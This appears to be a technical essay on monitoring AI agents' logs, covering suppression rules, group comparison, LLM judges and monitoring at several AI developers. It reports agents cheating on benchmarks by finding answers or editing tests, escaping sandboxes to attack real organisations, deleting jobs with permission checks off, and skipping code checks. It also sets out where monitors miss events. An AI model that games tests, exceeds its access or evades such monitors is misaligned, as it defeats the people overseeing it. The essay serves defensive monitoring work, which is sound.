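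A baseline built from those runs would count looking up the answer as normal. Comparing them with runs from the older Opus 4.6 would probably show the behavior clearly. When Cursor removed the Git history and restricted internet access, Opus 4.8's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%, while Opus 4.6's fell by less than one point. The score of Cursor's own model, Composer 2.5, fell by 20.7 points, so it would have made a poor comparison group.

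Models may cheat in different ways. ImpossibleBench (Zhong et al.) used a language model to classify successful cheating on tasks with contradictory tests. Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79% of these cases, while GPT-5 and o3 used each of four methods at least 14% of the time. Comparing GPT-5 with a Claude model could therefore reveal Claude's test edits and the special cases in GPT-5's code, but comparing two Claude models might reveal neither.

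The assumption looks weaker in *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026), where nearly every model tried to recover the answer to hard programming tasks. The models had no internet access and the projects contained no later versions, but the models searched anyway, using similar commands. Some looked for later versions in the Git history, then in Git's raw storage, and then across the rest of the disk. If such searches make up 8% of every group's events, the density difference is 0.08 − 0.08 = 0, and the searches don't stand out on the map. The models differed in how often and how far they searched, so a comparison might still have picked out those that searched most while making the rest look normal.

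Comparing the same models on easy and hard tasks might have worked better, because Gui found that cheating attempts were rare on easy problems and more common on hard ones. Hard tasks would also produce more honest searching and failed tests, so an analyst would have to read the events to tell these from cheating. The distinction also depends partly on how cheating is defined. Gui counts a plain `git log --all` as honest work because it is a routine command, even if it happens to show later versions, while any `git log` is cheating under the SWE-bench rule for Hodoscope.

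The analyst would also miss the set-up file that makes every agent print the database password if she compared the company's agents by model or by team. To find the problem, she would have to compare them with agents that do not use that file.

### Choosing groups and checking differences

A benchmark gives every model the same tasks, so a difference in behaviour probably comes from the model. In a company, developers choose both the model and the work, so a difference could come from either. If the web team prefers one model and the documentation team another, the first model's map will show many `.env` reads because of the web team's work. An analyst can group actions by model if the log records it, as Elastic's does, but that doesn't make the groups comparable. Running the old and new versions of an agent on the same tasks avoids this problem.

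Some differences also arise by chance when the sample is small. One agent stuck in a loop could run `git log` 40 times and make it look like a habit of its whole group. Hodoscope's developers call the density difference a visual guide and do not use it as a statistical test, so a reviewer needs further evidence before claiming that a model behaves in a certain way.

*Reliable Behavior Discovery via False Discovery Rate Control* (Madras, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how unreliable such claims can be. The researchers tested several methods in which a language model questions another model and reports patterns in its behaviour. Between 40% and 95% of the reported patterns were false. When the researchers used half of the questions to find patterns and the other half to test them, the false share fell to around their target of 10%, but the methods found 36% fewer real patterns on average.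 They did not test Hodoscope, which shows a reviewer real events instead of general claims, though the reviewer can still generalise too far from those events.

*Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) uses a similar check to compare two models. One language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes a difference between the two models. Another language model then uses that description to judge which of the two wrote answers that the describing model has not seen. For agent logs, an analyst could look for clusters in half of the traces and count the same behaviour in the other half. She should split the log by trace, not by event. Otherwise, the stuck agent's 40 commands would appear in both halves, and those in one half would seem to confirm a cluster found in the other.

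Hodoscope also ignores the order of events. It produces the same map whether an agent tests code before editing it or afterwards. TraceProbe, the tool in *What Resolve Rate Hides* (2026), compares order by aligning a trace with a reference trace and marking each block of events that appears in only one of them or in a different place. This could find a skipped or misplaced test if the reference trace shows a reasonable way to do the task.

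### Combining comparison with suppression rules

Comparing groups ranks a pattern lower when other groups share it, so nobody has to judge the pattern harmless, as they would to write a suppression rule. This saves work, and there is no list to update when the software changes. But harmful behaviour that is common in every group also ranks low, so reviewers can miss it.

Comparing groups is also less likely than the rules to reveal a rare event. In the example week, the rules left one download from an unknown host among 140 patterns. On Hodoscope's map, that download would probably sit among 4,000 ordinary ones with similar summaries, and one event in 100,000 would barely change the density. Zhong and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour in only a few traces may not form a visible cluster. Comparison therefore cannot replace the list for finding a single theft or deletion. It is better at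 finding harmful behaviour that is frequent enough for a rule writer to mistake it for routine.

An analyst can get some of the benefit without summaries or a map by counting how often each group's events match a suppression rule before she approves it. If `git log` makes up 2% of one model's events and 0.1% of the other models' events, she should read some of that model's traces first. Once the rule is in place, its counter can keep a separate total for each group, so later differences would still show up even though she no longer sees the events.

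Comparing groups can also help analysts notice missing events. If one model stops running the tests, the area for test runs turns blue on its map, and nobody has to decide beforehand that tests are important. Hodoscope's ranking for that model cannot list events that never happened, so the analyst has to look at the blue areas or the rankings for the other groups.

Hodoscope cost about $35 for the 11,855 events in the SWE-bench test, or 0.3 cents each. At that rate, Elastic's 200,000 daily events would cost about $590 a day, though Elastic's log entries are shorter, and cheaper models would also reduce the bill. Applying the suppression rules first would save most of the money, but it would also hide any harmful habit that matches a rule. A reasonable compromise is to map the events left after suppression regularly and the full log occasionally, such as after a model update.

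After examining a cluster, the analyst can write a new suppression rule if it is harmless, or a new signature if it is harmful. Sometimes fixing the cause is better than either. On Commit0, that meant removing the history from the agents' copies. Ranum similarly rebuilt his mail table instead of suppressing the warning.

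## How are deployed agents monitored this way?

An analyst can read a few hundred patterns a week from one log. A large company's agents produce far more than that, at all hours, so several companies have put a language model between the filter and the analyst. A first stage that uses little compute discards most of the activity. An LLM judge then examines the rest, and the analyst sees only what the judge passes on.

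### What the first stage saves

Suppose the first stage costs f per event, the judge costs j per event, and the first stage removes a share r of all events:

```
cost per event without a first stage = j
cost per event with a first stage    = f + (1 − r) · j
share of the cost saved              = r − f/j
```

Matching text against suppression rules costs almost nothing, so removing a share of the events cuts the total cost by nearly the same share. If a judge costs 0.2 cents per event, reading all 100,000 events in the example week costs $200. The first round of rules removes 91% of the events and cuts the cost to $18, and the second round cuts it to $1.80.

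The first stage can also be a small language model. If it costs a tenth as much as the judge, it adds $20 a week, and the total after removing 99.1% of the events is $21.80. Most of that is the cost of the filter, so removing even more events barely lowers the total.

This arithmetic assumes that the judge can decide from one event at a time. Often it can't, as when Claude called a `git log` command routine because it had not seen what the agent did with the result. The judge may need the whole trace. Suppose the week's events come from 1,000 traces of 100 events each, and the events left after filtering are spread among them at random:

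| Rules in place | Events removed | Cost of reading the remaining events | Traces with an event left | Cost of reading those traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | $200 | 100% | $200 |
| Round 1 | 91% | $18 | almost 100% | $200 |
| Rounds 1 and 2 | 99.1% | $1.80 | 60% | $119 |
| Rounds 1 to 3 | 99.8% | $0.40 | 18% | $36 |

Filtering out 99.1% of events cuts the cost by only about 40% if the judge has to read every trace that contains a remaining event. The actual cost would probably be lower, because an agent that runs into trouble tends to take several unusual actions in the same trace.

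The table can also help an analyst decide when to stop writing rules. The third round takes the analyst 6 hours and 40 minutes. It saves $83 a week if the judge reads whole traces, but only $1.40 a week if the judge reads single events, which hardly justifies the time.

A better judge cannot recover bad events that the first stage filters out. If the first stage passes on 90% of the bad events and the judge flags 90% of those, 81% of the bad events reach a person. A perfect judge would raise that to only 90%.

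### Elastic's download rules

The trial closest to Ranum's method took place in June 2026, when Elastic filtered downloads on its own cloud servers, not the log of its coding agents. Intruders often fetch their tools with the download programs curl and wget, so Elastic has detection rules for both. Cloud servers also run these programs constantly to fetch packages and settings, so a rule that checks only the program's name and the web address produces too many alerts about harmless downloads.

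Elastic recommends first counting the downloads by destination. The most frequent hosts are the best candidates for a list of known-good hosts, provided they are stable and clearly harmless. Ranum sorted his laptop's log by frequency for the same reason.

The rule then extracts the destination from each command and drops downloads from known-good hosts. It replaces passwords and access tokens with a placeholder, groups the remaining commands by machine and destination, and sends a limited number of these groups to a language model. The model returns a verdict and a confidence score. An analyst gets an alert only if the verdict is "true positive" or "suspicious" and the confidence is above 0.7.

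Elastic ran the wget version for seven days. Three destinations remained after filtering. The model examined all three, and none led to an alert. The original detection rules stayed on throughout.

Splitting the work this way addresses the problem Hicks couldn't solve. Elastic says its list of exceptions grows every time the environment changes, which happens constantly for these two programs. With a model behind the filter, people write exceptions only for the busiest hosts and leave the rare ones to the model, so nobody has to write the equivalent of round 3's 200 rules.

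Three cases are too few to judge whether the model would recognise an attack, and a week without alerts looks the same whether nothing bad happened or the model missed something.

The example rule that Elastic published for others to adapt also has gaps. It drops any command in which it cannot find a destination, although commands that cannot be parsed should stay in the remainder. For example, `curl -K -` takes its web address from another program's output, so the rule would find no address in the command and discard the download. The known-good list also includes Google's public file storage, where any customer, including an attacker, can put files. Elastic describes that entry as broad in a comment beside it and suggests narrowing it.

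### Google's search for outliers

Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview* describes a product with a different kind of first layer, which uses statistical methods and small machine-learning models to flag sessions that stand out. A second layer gives a verdict on those sessions and explains it in plain language. A third examines individual tool calls and their parameters. The product covers agents that customers build with Google's development kit and run on Google's platform. It was still in private preview in September 2026.

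In an example from Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior*, a user asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time, and the agent calls its `list_inventory` tool repeatedly until it has gone through the whole catalogue. No call fails or breaks an explicit policy. The first layer of Google's system flags the session for the number and repetition of the calls. A language model then analyzes the exchange, classifies it as systematic copying, and reports a critical problem with a probability of 95%.

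A suppression rule for `list_inventory` would have removed all these calls. A counter on the rule might have shown the increase, but only if one user's activity was large enough to change the total. Google's approach suits this kind of problem better and doesn't require anyone to write a list of harmless patterns.

It is less suited to catching a harmful session of ordinary size. Suppose an agent answers a customer's question with its usual three tool calls, but emails the answer to an address it has never used before. The number and order of calls are normal, so the first layer won't pass the session on unless one of its models examines addresses. Suppression rules that list the permitted addresses would not match this email, so it would stay in the remainder.

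Removal passes on an event that nobody anticipated unless a rule excludes it, while outlier selection drops the event unless something about it stands out. Van Rooij described this asymmetry in 1996, and by his argument Google's first layer has the riskier default.

The 95% in the example is the system's own estimate for one invented case, and Google's overview gives no error rates. The user might also have had a good reason to export the catalogue. The product requires logs that contain prompts and responses, so the model can at least check what the user asked for. Elastic left prompts and responses out of its coding-agent log.

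The analysis runs separately from the agent, so it doesn't slow it down, but an action may finish before a finding appears. Customers can set the agent to block later tool calls if a finding is serious enough. Google is also working on letting customers define their own anomalies, in ordinary language and with fixed rules, and test these definitions on past traffic before using them. Debian similarly advises its rule writers to test their rules on past logs first.

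### Authorised work that looks like an attack

Snowflake, a company that sells cloud data storage and analysis, screens its staff's agents with two language models. A small, fast model filters out the traces it classifies as benign. A stronger model examines the rest with additional context, such as the user's role and permissions.

Snowflake's staff reviewed 610 sessions that the detector had flagged. In its account of that review, Snowflake gives these results:

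| Reviewers' conclusion | Sessions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Authorised engineering or security work | 561 | 92.0% |
| Confirmed detection | 21 | 3.4% |
| More context needed | 26 | 4.3% |
| Possible detection | 2 | 0.3% |

Even if all the unresolved sessions were dangerous, only 8% of the flags would have been right. Most of the other flags were for ordinary jobs that involve the same steps as an attack, such as checking permissions, troubleshooting a system or reviewing its defences. Snowflake concluded that neither the technique an agent used nor the model's confidence was a good substitute for context, which is a reason to be wary of Elastic's rule, since it relies on a confidence threshold.

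The reviewers needed to know who had set the goal, whether the agent had stayed within its permitted limits, and whether anything serious had happened. A single event usually doesn't contain all of that information. The confirmed cases included people directing agents to do something harmful and agents going beyond what people had asked for. In some cases, other controls had blocked the attempt.

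Snowflake warns against treating these figures as the detector's accuracy in deployment. The reviewers applied a conservative standard, and 26 cases remained unresolved. They also looked only at sessions the detector had flagged, so the review cannot show how many dangerous sessions the detector missed.

Two other trials suggest how context affects what the detector flags. One covered about 6,000 sessions from staff who test the company's security by attacking its systems. The detector first found risky activity by every one of them, but raised no alerts once it took account of the testing they were authorised to do. The other trial covered about 12,000 traces from a control group of engineers, and the detector flagged three of them. One engineer's agent had gone wrong and stopped a process for every user of a shared workspace. The other two engineers were doing development work that looked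 like mapping a network.

Context can also hide a real attack, as an over-broad suppression rule would. The second stage may treat the attack as authorised if someone has stolen a tester's account or a manager has recorded the tester's permissions too broadly.

Snowflake had three language models read every trace in the evaluation, including those its detector labeled benign, and sent cases to people when the models disagreed. Other two-stage systems could copy this precaution. It can reveal what the first stage wrongly discards, although it fails if all three models make the same mistake. Snowflake does not say how many missed cases it found.

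The detector now processes about 18,000 traces a day inside the company and flags fewer than 0.2% of them. That is at most about 36 a day, which a small team could review. If the proportions in the 610 sessions still held, one or two of those flags a day would be real.

### Unusual but harmless commands as training data

If most unusual activity is harmless, a security team can use it to train a classifier to recognize harmless activity, rather than as a source of alerts. Gelman and Bergeron (2025) argue for this approach in *Sophos AI at Black Hat USA ’25*, based on experiments with commands from Sophos's customers.

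A classifier learns from commands that people have labelled harmless or malicious. Simple, common harmless commands are the easiest to label, so rare and complicated ones are missing from the training data. Once deployed, the classifier tends to label these commands malicious.

Gelman and Bergeron used anomaly detection to fill the gap. During January 2025 they processed about 50 million different commands a day. They described each command with features such as its randomness and its use of particular characters, then applied three standard methods for finding outliers. Many of the outliers differed only in a file name or a parameter, so they removed near-duplicates. OpenAI's o3-mini model labelled the remaining commands as harmless or malicious, and Gelman and Bergeron added the commands it labelled harmless to the classifier's training data. They also tried a version that needed fewer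 resources, using a sample of 4 million commands a day.

The evaluation measured the chance that the classifier scores a random malicious command higher than a random harmless one. A chance of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Experts had labelled the test commands, which came largely from real investigations.

| Source of the original labels | Original data only | With anomalies from all commands | With anomalies from the sample |
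|---|---|---|---|
| Text rules, sandbox tests and customer cases | 0.614 | 0.894 | 0.806 |
| Text rules alone | 0.707 | 0.769 | 0.708 |

The improvement in the first row is large, but that classifier started out worse than the one trained on text rules alone, so part of the gain may come from repairing a weakness in its training set. The version in the second row made almost no difference. On a second test, with commands from the three weeks after the training period, every classifier already scored above 0.99, so there was little left to improve.

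Sophos also reports that o3-mini's harmless labels were right almost 100% of the time, which analysts confirmed on a week of anomalies. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because if one anomaly in a thousand is malicious, a model that labels everything harmless is right 99.9% of the time. It better supports using the labels as training data, where a few mistakes do limited damage, than using them to write suppression rules, where one wrong rule can hide the same attack every day.

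These commands did not come specifically from AI agents, though the argument may apply even more strongly to agents. In Sophos's 2026 data, coding agents set off rules for credential theft and disguised commands during apparently ordinary work. A classifier needs complicated harmless commands like these in its training data. Its disadvantage is that it only gives a score, whereas an analyst can read a list of suppression rules to see what it removes.

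### OpenAI's monitors

AI developers can afford to have language models read much more of what their agents do. Elastic and Google look mainly at actions and messages, but a developer can also read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts.

OpenAI had monitored its internal coding agents this way for some time before July 2026, when agents it was testing for hacking skills escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models and data. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI says its earlier monitoring had focused on internal coding rather than research work such as these tests. It has since extended the monitoring and aims to cover all work in which a model has access to tools.

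OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the new system. Small classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token, the word or word fragment that a model produces in one step. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which use more computing power and examine the agent's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. OpenAI aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot rule out a real problem within another 30 minutes.

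This system's first stage also takes little compute, but its classifiers detect signs of trouble instead of removing known-benign patterns. Signatures also detect signs of trouble, but the classifiers are trained and may recognise more than a fixed phrase would. A company that uses another developer's model through an online service could not copy this stage, because it cannot see the model's internal activity.

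OpenAI estimates that monitoring agents adds roughly 20% to the computing power used to run their models, though this varies considerably between workloads. OpenAI has not said what share of its computing it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, so the total is unknown. The 20% covers all the monitoring stages together, so it can't be used to work out how much computing power the first stage saves.

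OpenAI says the current system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but it is the company's own estimate, made after it knew what the agents had done.

Detection had also partly worked before the incident. On 27 June a conventional security tool reported probing of the research network. Staff traced this to a hacking test in which agents were using a software package server to leave each other messages and reach other machines. The staff on call advised that the test did not need to stop. Eight days later, after the server crashed, investigators found that agents had taken administrator control of it. The agents got out to the internet in July through a different flaw, so stopping the June test might not have prevented the break-in. But the warning had reached people who could act on it, and they misjudged how serious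 it was.

Anthropic had a similar problem with automated checks on its training environments, the simulated tasks in which its models learn. The company's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings as false positives, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Human reviewers in a second stage can therefore miss events too, and they seem likely to miss more if most earlier warnings were false.

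### Anthropic's samples

Anthropic monitors its internal agents offline, which means that a language model reads their activity afterwards and cannot stop it. The sampling rates appear in ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blog's summary of a 186-page document that covers February to July:

| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share read |
|---|---|---|
| Responses with extended reasoning from common agent programs | Response only | All |
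| Responses with extended reasoning and signs of tool use | Response only | 5% |
| Tool calls with a significant effect, from common coding agents | Prompt and response | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and response | 0.2% |
| Everything else | Prompt and response | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second step filters out false positives and leaves about 50 traces a week for researchers to read. Roughly half of the text from the agent programs eventually reaches the monitor that also reads prompts. The monitor that reads every response from common agent programs does not receive the prompt, so it has less of the context that Snowflake's reviewers found essential.

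The monitor that reads both prompts and responses covers 25% of the tool calls that could have a significant effect, but at most 0.2% of other traffic. This prioritizes calls by their possible harm rather than their familiarity. A suppression list could apply the same principle by never filtering out certain kinds of action, such as deleting data, however routine they are.

The monitor samples events within each category, which finds different things from a suppression list. In the example week, a 0.2% sample and three rounds of suppression rules each leave 200 of the 100,000 events. The rules are certain to leave the download from the unknown host, but the sample has only a 1 in 500 chance of including it. An event like this would have to happen about 350 times for the sample to have an even chance of including one.

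Random sampling is better than filtering at catching harmful actions that an agent repeats often. Suppose the faulty set-up file prints the database password once in each of the week's 1,000 traces, and an analyst has suppressed the command because it is so common. The events left after filtering will never include it, but a 0.2% random sample has an 86% chance of including it at least once in a week. The filtering loop would therefore benefit from a small random sample of the events that the rules remove. This would be cheap, since 200 events cost 40 cents at the judge's price in the earlier example.

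Serious incidents can happen in the traffic that is monitored least. According to ai.rud.is, the cyber incidents that led Anthropic to raise its estimate of the risk from misaligned models all occurred in traffic that the company sampled at a rate of 0.2%.

Some activity was not monitored. In one case, an employee whose use of AI was not logged gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of old instructions, the agent started sub-agents with permission checks turned off, and one of them deleted many jobs. Anthropic noticed because the jobs were missing. It believes the sub-agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this. A tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking the monitoring system and found several new weaknesses, some of which Anthropic has fixed.

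Anthropic had already said in its April 2026 risk update that it aimed to improve coverage. At the end of August, it said it had extended offline monitoring to most other internal uses of its most capable agents, so the rates in the table may no longer apply.

### A search through 141,006 test runs

Anthropic also searched its old records after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that the company reviewed 141,006 runs of hacking tests in which Claude could have obtained internet access. It found three incidents in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. They involved six runs, or about one in 23,500.

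In each test, the prompt told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open. In the most serious case, Claude attacked a real company in four runs because the company's website had the same name as the fictional target, and it reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. In another case, Claude published a malicious software package that 15 real systems downloaded and ran. The earliest incidents dated from April, and the two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed them.

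Anthropic explains only the first part of the screening. It limited the review to runs in which internet access was possible, then looked for evidence that Claude had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. It does not say whether it searched with language models, keywords or something else. A person spending one minute on each run would need about 2,350 hours to review them all. Anthropic found the first suspicious transcripts on the day it began, 23 July, and had identified all three incidents by the next day, so software almost certainly did most of the searching.

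Anthropic knew what to look for in this search because of OpenAI's disclosure. Until then, it had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of its test transcripts. Filtering out known-benign actions might have uncovered the problem earlier, because a sealed test should contact only a short list of simulated machines. A connection to a public package index would match no rule for those machines and would stand out among the entries left. The rules would have to use the machines' network addresses, though, because a rule that allowed any connection to the target's name would have hidden the attack on the real company with the same name.

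Anthropic has since added a classifier that runs during tests. If a model tries to escape or unexpectedly gains internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. This kind of monitoring is still needed when models are tested before release. In a later assessment of the incidents, Anthropic says its pre-release checks did not lead it to expect misalignment this severe.

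### Repeated suppression on agent logs

None of these developers describes having people repeatedly suppress harmless patterns in its own agents' logs, read what remains and write more rules. Elastic filters known-good downloads on its servers and logs what its coding agents do, but the June trial did not combine the two. Snowflake uses a small language model as its filter, Google uses statistics, OpenAI uses classifiers that read internal activity, and Anthropic uses samples.

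Part of the reason may be that a developer that runs its own models can expand monitoring by using more computing power, whereas suppression rules take up analysts' time whenever the agents change. Help Net Security's *OpenAI tightens defenses after AI agents breach research environment* reports that AI systems at OpenAI already triage almost all initial security alerts before an analyst sees them.

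Some developers may also use suppression rules without publishing them. A list of the patterns a monitor ignores would help an attacker or an agent trying to avoid notice. Anthropic withheld the specific weaknesses of its monitoring from the public version of its August report to keep them out of search engines and future models' training data.

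## How can a suppression rule hide the event that matters?

An *over-broad rule* is a suppression rule that also matches events its author would have wanted to see. It hides those events without warning, and it can look better than a good rule because it leaves the analyst less to read.

### One event fewer

The 200 events left in the example week include the download from an unknown host because the rule that removed the other 4,000 curl commands matched only downloads from the usual package index. If the analyst had been in a hurry and written the rule to cover every curl command, it would have removed all 4,001, including that download, and left 199 events.

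She can lose the same event without writing a careless rule, as with Drain's template `curl -O *`. Replacing each web address with a placeholder during normalisation has the same effect:

```
curl -O https://index.example/alpha.whl     →  curl -O <URL>
curl -O https://unknown.example/setup.sh    →  curl -O <URL>
```

The pattern matches 4,001 events. If she reads 20 of them at random before approving it, she has a 0.5% chance of seeing the one that matters. She will almost certainly see 20 package downloads and suppress the pattern.

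| | Curl commands removed | Events left | Patterns left | Unfamiliar download |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule names the package index | 4,000 | 200 | 140 | Reaches review |
| Rule covers every curl command | 4,001 | 199 | 139 | Removed |
| Normalisation masks whole addresses | 4,001 | 199 | 139 | Removed |

Neither error is noticeable in the volume figures. The share of events removed rises from 99.800% to 99.801%. The rule's match count is one higher than it should be, but the number of downloads changes every week anyway. Even if downloads occurred independently, a weekly total of about 4,000 would typically vary by around 63 in either direction, and real totals probably vary more because agents download libraries in batches.

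A more useful check is to list the values behind each placeholder before approving the pattern. For `curl -O <URL>`, the reviewer would count the commands by host and get two lines, showing 4,000 commands for the package index and 1 for the unknown host. She could read those lines in a few seconds, whereas nobody would read all 4,001 commands. If a placeholder hides thousands of different hosts or folders, the list will be too long to check, and that is a good reason not to suppress the pattern as it stands.

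She can also make the rule match on more fields. A rule for the package index could require the program to be curl, the host to be the index, the file to be a library, and the command to fetch data instead of sending it. With each added condition, fewer events she did not anticipate can match the rule.

The rule should also match the whole command, as Debian recommends for log lines. Agents often join several commands on one line, such as `cd app && npm test`, which enters a folder and runs the tests there. A rule for anything that starts with `cd` would remove both that line and `cd app && rm -r data`, which deletes the data in the folder.

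Narrow rules break more often, as Debian's did, but they are quick to repair. If the package index moves to a new address, its 4,000 downloads reappear in the remainder as one pattern, which the analyst can recognise in a couple of minutes.

### Hiding an event and never storing it

If the analyst discovers that her curl rule was too broad, she can narrow it and run it again on the same log. She will then see the download, though later than she should have. This works only if the rule hid the event from review and the log still contains it. Some filters discard events before storage, and correcting such a filter helps only with future events.

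Elastic uses a filter of the second kind on its employees' computers, and Jewitt describes the setup in *How Elastic Infosec Optimizes Defend for Cost and Performance*. The computers run Elastic Defend, security software that records what every program does, including the files it changes and the connections it makes. When Elastic's security team first installed it, without any filters of its own, each workstation produced an average of 48,000 events an hour, nearly half as many as the example company's agents log in a week. Many of these events came from the software that manages the computers.

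The team started with a small group of workstations from different parts of the company, filtered the noisiest events, and added more machines each week. Their method resembles Ranum's. They counted events by type, program, file path and computer, and looked for noise that came from software on most of the machines. When one computer was much noisier than the rest, they looked for a fault. One Linux system had a broken script that crashed and restarted thousands of times per second. Instead of filtering out those events, the team had the owner fix the script.

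One of the filters Jewitt describes drops the events logged on Macs when the container software Docker runs `ps`, a command that lists running programs, to check on its containers. Docker does this regularly, which produced more than 153 million events a month, over twenty times as many as Elastic's coding agents logged. Another filter, for Linux, drops every modification of a file whose name ends in "log", but keeps the events in which a program creates or deletes such a file.

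A filter for Docker can match both the command and the program that runs it, so the same command from any other program stays in the log. The log-file filter, as Jewitt describes it, matches only the type of change and the ending of the file name. It would therefore also drop the record of an intruder altering a log to remove evidence, which Bellovin warned that attackers often do. Adding the names of the programs that normally write to each log would narrow the filter but would mean more filters to maintain.

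Elastic drops these events on the workstation, so they never reach its central store. Its malware protections still work because they do not depend on the events being sent. But an investigator who later wants to know which program changed a certain log file will find no record of it there.

Discarding events before storing them saves a lot of space for workstations but little for agents. If an event takes up one kilobyte, 1,100 workstations that each run for eight hours would produce about 420 gigabytes a day at the unfiltered rate. The 200,000 events a day from Elastic's coding agents would take up about 0.2 gigabytes, or 73 gigabytes a year. A company therefore has little reason to discard agent events and can store them all, applying suppression rules only to what people read. An agent log that includes prompts and file contents would be much larger, so a company might reasonably delete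 those fields after a few months and keep the rest.

### The same action in a different task

A rule that matches only one exact command can still be too broad if the command is harmless for some tasks but not others, as with the `.env` reads. Suppose a backup agent exports the customer database every night, and the analyst suppresses that command. The rule also hides an identical export by an agent that was asked to fix the layout of a web page.

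In the summer of 2026, a developer built a monitor that blocked an agent session if the agent did any of several things that intruders do, such as writing to a system folder, using `sudo` to run a command with administrator rights, or installing a file that would run again later. The rules also stopped a lot of harmless work, which showed the developer how little a single action can reveal. The developer then changed the rules so that one such action no longer blocked a session by itself.

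| | Harmful sessions blocked | Harmless sessions blocked | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad single-action rules in force | 50.0% | 48.8% | 1.2 points |
| Rules demoted | 9.1% | 4.7% | 4.4 points |

False alarms fell by about 90%, but the number of harmful sessions caught also fell, by about 80%. The developer concluded that the rules had been detecting ordinary administrative work and had caught harmful sessions only because harmful agents also use `sudo`. In a comparison of matched sessions, the rule for detecting privilege escalation fired on 33 harmful sessions and 33 harmless ones.

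How bad this is depends on how common harmful sessions are. ai.rud.is reports that in a hacking test by the UK's AI Security Institute, 10 of 122 runs (about 8%) led to unapproved actions against real targets. At that rate, out of 1,000 sessions, the original rules would have blocked 40 harmful ones and 449 harmless ones, and the demoted rules about 7 harmful ones and 43 harmless ones. Demoting the rules would therefore raise precision from 8% to 14% but lower recall from 50% to 9%.

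The result comes from one person's monitor, and the developer admits that an earlier paper gives two conflicting sets of figures for the same measure, so the exact figures deserve little weight. The developer also has a business in this field, although such an unflattering result does little to promote it. The conclusion fits what Sophos and Snowflake found, that authorised work and attacks share many steps.

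These were rules for flagging events, but suppression rules have the same problem. If `sudo` appears equally often in harmful and harmless sessions, suppressing it removes both kinds of use, and keeping it leaves many routine events to review. The rule needs more information than the action provides. For the database export, it could suppress the event only if the backup agent ran the command and its task was the nightly backup. An export by any other agent, or by an agent whose task is unknown, would then reach review.

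A rule with a task condition works only if the log records the task. Elastic leaves prompts out of its coding-agent log, but a short label or ticket number would be enough and would not expose anyone's conversation. Perhaps a few dozen of the 272 rules in the example would need a task condition.

A list of what each task permits should not be enough on its own to suppress an event. In another of the developer's tests, each agent came with an accurate declaration of the tools it was allowed to use. False alarms fell from 42% to zero, but the share of harmful cases that escaped detection rose from 26% to 100%, because all 54 harmful cases used only permitted tools. Task and identity should make a suppression rule harder to match, but in this test they were sufficient reason to ignore an event. An agent trying to avoid notice could also imitate permitted patterns.

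### Harmless steps in a harmful order

Suppression rules can hide a harmful sequence of events when each event looks normal on its own. For example, an agent might read a table of customer records, save part of it to a file, and copy the file to a storage folder that outside partners can open. Agents do each of these things every day, so an analyst might have a narrow, sensible rule to filter out each one, and together the three rules would remove the entire record of a data leak.

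Narrowing the rules further would not help, because the harm comes from the combination of steps. A check for combinations needs the complete trace, including the steps that suppression removes, so it should run before suppression or on a separate, unfiltered copy of the log.

The analyst could also turn off some of the rules for the rest of a trace after a sensitive event. For example, once an agent has read customer records, all its later network events would go to review, even familiar ones. Suppose 20 of the week's 1,000 traces include such a read. The agents average four package downloads per trace, so at most about 80 downloads would return to the remainder. These would share one pattern, so the extra review would be manageable.

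A check for sequences can also easily be too broad. After the break-in at Hugging Face, where agents had stored instructions in data sets and read them back, the same developer wrote a detector for any step that uses a file the session has just written. It stopped every harmless data-processing agent in the developer's tests, because such agents routinely write out their results and read them back to check them. The developer has not found a fix.

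The steps may also be in different traces, days apart. ai.rud.is reports that Anthropic is moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly for this reason. The company says it has seen attackers use stolen accounts or access keys against the customers who owned them, and that it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. Looking back across requests is still possible if a suppression rule only hides events, but not if it discards them.

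Adding up suspicion across sessions also has drawbacks. The developer's monitor carried half of each session's risk score over to the next. A session just below the alarm level needed 0.12 of inherited risk to trigger the alarm, but the monitor capped the score at 0.20 before halving it, so the session could inherit at most 0.10 and the alarm could never sound. All 24 of the developer's tests had passed because they checked the arithmetic but not whether the total could reach the threshold. With the cap corrected, carrying risk over increased false alarms two- to fivefold.

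### Misbehaviour that looks routine

An analyst is likely to suppress frequent misbehaviour early on, such as printing the database password in every run. Suppose the company's developers have set up a check that runs whenever anyone saves a version of the code and blocks the save if the code contains a password. The check is slow, and the agents skip it 1,500 times in the week by saving with `git commit --no-verify`. An analyst reviewing the most frequent commands first sees a common Git command that every agent uses, much like the `git log` commands that revealed cheating on Commit0.

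Comparing this week with last week would not help if the agents have always used the option, because the baseline would already include it. The analyst has to look up what the option does. A list of actions that no rule may suppress makes her less likely to forget. The list might include switching off a check, deleting data, reading stored passwords, changing who has access, and altering the log or the suppression rules. The filter checks this list first, so a listed action reaches review even if a suppression rule also matches it.

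Such a list is a set of signatures, so it covers only the actions that someone thought of. This gap matters less here than in a search for known trouble, because events on neither list are still left after filtering.

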